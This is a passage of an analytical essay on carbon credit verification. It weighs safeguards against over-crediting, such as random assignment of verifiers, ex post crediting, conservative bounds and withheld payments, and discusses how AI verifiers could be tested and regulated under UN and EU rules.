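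*Improving Carbon Credit Markets* (Delacote, L'Horty and colleagues, 2026) suggests running a few randomised trials alongside cheaper methods on the same projects to measure the cheaper methods' accuracy. This seems like the best use of expensive trials. An AI verifier that matched the results of several trials could then check other projects of the same type, though its accuracy might not hold if a new region or a higher carbon price changed who applies.

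Simulated landscapes cost much less. A programmer writes rules for where people clear forest, sets a project's true saving at 100 hectares, and has the simulated developer pick plots at low risk of clearing for a reason missing from the verifier's data. If the verifier reports 180 hectares, the registry learns that this kind of selection can inflate the estimate by 80 hectares. Failing a simple simulation shows that a verifier isn't ready for real forests, but passing is weaker evidence that it is ready, because real developers and farmers don't follow a programmer's rules.

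### What each safeguard can fix

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment and payment by a third party | Lenient verifiers get more business | Gujarat experiment, as part of a package | An independent body to run it |
| Back-checks | False field data | Same package | Travel and fieldwork |
| No choice of data or method for applicants | Picking the most generous estimate | Studies of forest baselines | Standard rules may suit unusual projects badly |
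| Limits on resubmission | Trying until a file passes | Experiments on scientific papers | Honest mistakes are harder to correct |
| Hidden test cases | Errors of a known kind | Placebo tests exposed a biased method | Regular supply of new cases |
| Several independent estimators | Errors peculiar to one method | Good for averaging, weak for votes by similar models | More data and analysis |
| Crediting ex post | Wrong forecasts | Better accuracy in placebo areas | Uncertain income for developers |
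| Issuing at a conservative bound | Random error | Mostly arithmetic | Fewer credits for real projects |
| Withheld payment or clawback | Errors found later | Little direct evidence; C-Quest is a warning | Developers need other finance |

Although an AI verifier has no financial interest of its own, its vendor still wants the fee, so developers could shop for a lenient verifier. Random assignment and payment from a central fund, as in Gujarat, could prevent this. The body that assigns verifiers should be one whose income, unlike Verra's, does not depend on the number of credits. Delacote and colleagues propose an independent evaluator modelled on J-PAL, a research network that tests anti-poverty programmes. Their proposal would let developers help fund the evaluator, so it would need firm rules to keep developers from influencing who gets hired.

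AI makes it easier to take choices away from applicants. If the rules permit four satellite maps, software can run all four and use the average, which would take a human auditor much longer. The applicant can then no longer gain by picking the map with the highest estimate. If the four estimates are unbiased and independent, averaging them also halves the typical error.

Limits on resubmission are less effective for AI verifiers than they would be for human auditors, because a developer can practise on a similar model in private. A registry can't prevent that, but it can run each file several times and average the scores, which removes most of the benefit of resubmitting the same text. The registry should still let developers correct mistakes, as long as they list every change and a different version of the verifier checks the new file.

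Back-checks carry over almost unchanged, because somebody still has to visit the households to find out whether a survey is false.

### Crediting afterwards and holding something back

Ex post crediting wouldn't delay credits, according to Swinfield and colleagues, because registries already wait to measure clearing inside the project. Its main drawback is that developers can't predict their income as well. Delacote and colleagues point out that the current system passes this risk to society, since companies use credits for reductions that never happened.

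The method also suits forest projects much better than energy and industrial projects, which account for most credits. Satellites make it fairly easy to compare forests, but emissions from energy and industry are harder to track.

A registry can allow for random error by issuing fewer credits than its best estimate:

credited saving = estimated saving − 1.28 × typical error

If the result is negative, the registry issues nothing. With normally distributed errors, the true saving is at least as large as this bound 90% of the time. The table shows the average hectares credited to a project that really saves 100 hectares and to one that saves none.

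| True saving | Typical error | Credited at the best estimate | Credited at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 108 | 27 |
| 0 | 100 | 40 | 5 |
| 100 | 30 | 100 | 62 |
| 0 | 30 | 12 | 1 |

The bound removes nearly all the credits for the project that does nothing, but when the typical error is large, it also removes about three quarters of the credits for the real project. A more accurate verifier lets honest developers keep many more of their credits, which gives them a reason to pay for better data.

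However, the bound does little to correct bias. In the first section's example, subtracting 128 hectares for random error would still leave credit for 572 hectares when only 100 were saved.

The Paris Agreement's crediting mechanism has also become more cautious. In its first issuance, it granted about 40% fewer credits than older systems would have, according to a UN statement in Dodds's *UN carbon market approves first‑ever issuance of credits under the Paris Agreement* (2026). A cut of that size would help but might not be enough, since it would reduce the over-crediting ratio of forest projects with a ratio of 4.1 to about 2.5.

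Clawback, which means recovering credits or money after an error is found, works only if the developer can still pay. C-Quest, for example, went into liquidation four months after its credits were cancelled. Withholding part of the payment is safer. Delacote and colleagues suggest that buyers cover a project's basic costs upfront and pay the rest when an evaluation confirms the results. *Carbon credits*, from the French agricultural research institute INRAE, describes a similar plan in which the early payment counts only as a contribution to climate action, and companies could use the credits towards their own targets only after the later payment.

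Ben Groom, an economist who worked on this plan, argues in the University of Exeter's *Researchers point the way to restoring trust in carbon credits* that developers should have to agree to the evaluation before they start. Otherwise, developers who expect a bad result could drop out, leaving only flattering evaluations.

Evaluations of single projects are often wrong, so a developer could lose the final payment through bad luck. Averaging the results of 16 projects would cut the typical error to a quarter of a single project's if the errors were independent. Averaging would help much less if all 16 relied on the same flawed verifier.

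A registry could likewise hold back part of an AI vendor's fee until back-checks and placebo tests show how accurate the vendor's model was. The vendor would then lose money if it tuned the model to please developers.

### Fewer credits at higher prices

Developers can reasonably object that strict rules would shrink the supply of credits and raise prices. Some good projects would fail because they couldn't find investors, and communities that depend on carbon income could lose it. Swinfield and colleagues agree that registries would issue far fewer forest credits and that prices would have to rise.

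Real reductions already cost more than the price of a credit. If a credit costs $10 and the over-crediting ratio is 4.1, a buyer pays $41 for each real tonne. A developer who sells 410,000 credits at that price earns $4.1 million for 100,000 tonnes of real reductions. With accurate rules, the same developer would sell 100,000 credits and need to charge $41 for each to earn the same amount. The cost per real tonne would not change, but a company that emitted 100,000 tonnes could no longer claim to have offset them for $1 million.

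This reply is convincing about what companies may claim, but forests may still get less money than before, because some buyers may leave when they see the real price. The evidence on whether buyers will pay for quality is mixed. Delacote and colleagues report that credits with the ICVCM's label sell at a significant premium, but that individual projects with better ratings often don't get higher prices. Delacote and colleagues would let developers keep selling unevaluated credits as contributions that don't count against a company's emissions, which could preserve some of the funding.

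Britain's Woodland Carbon Code already lets landowners either receive credits based on a forecast or wait for verification and get a higher price, according to Rau and colleagues. The forecast-based credits help owners who need money early, as long as buyers can tell them apart from verified ones.

### What the UN and EU rules require

Under the Paris Agreement's mechanism, a UN Supervisory Body accredits auditors after the UNFCCC lets governments and other interested parties comment on the applicants. The mechanism has a standard for leakage as well as the baseline standard described in the first section, according to ESG Post's *UN adopts key standards to strengthen Paris carbon credit mechanism*. The campaign group Carbon Market Watch still considers the wider rules for international carbon trading too weak to ensure high-quality credits (*CMW feedback to call for evidence on international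 credits in 2040 target*, 2026).

The EU's Carbon Removals and Carbon Farming Regulation, adopted in 2024, creates a voluntary certification system. Firms that audit projects need approval from national authorities and must be independent of the operators they check. The regulation gives standardised baselines priority over those operators write themselves, and it requires conservative treatment of uncertainty. For carbon farming, it allows remote sensing and modelling alongside on-site measurements.

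Both systems approve audit firms, but a firm can change the software it relies on without losing its approval. The two authorities could close this gap by approving each version of an AI verifier separately, after testing it on planted errors and placebo areas that the vendor has never seen.
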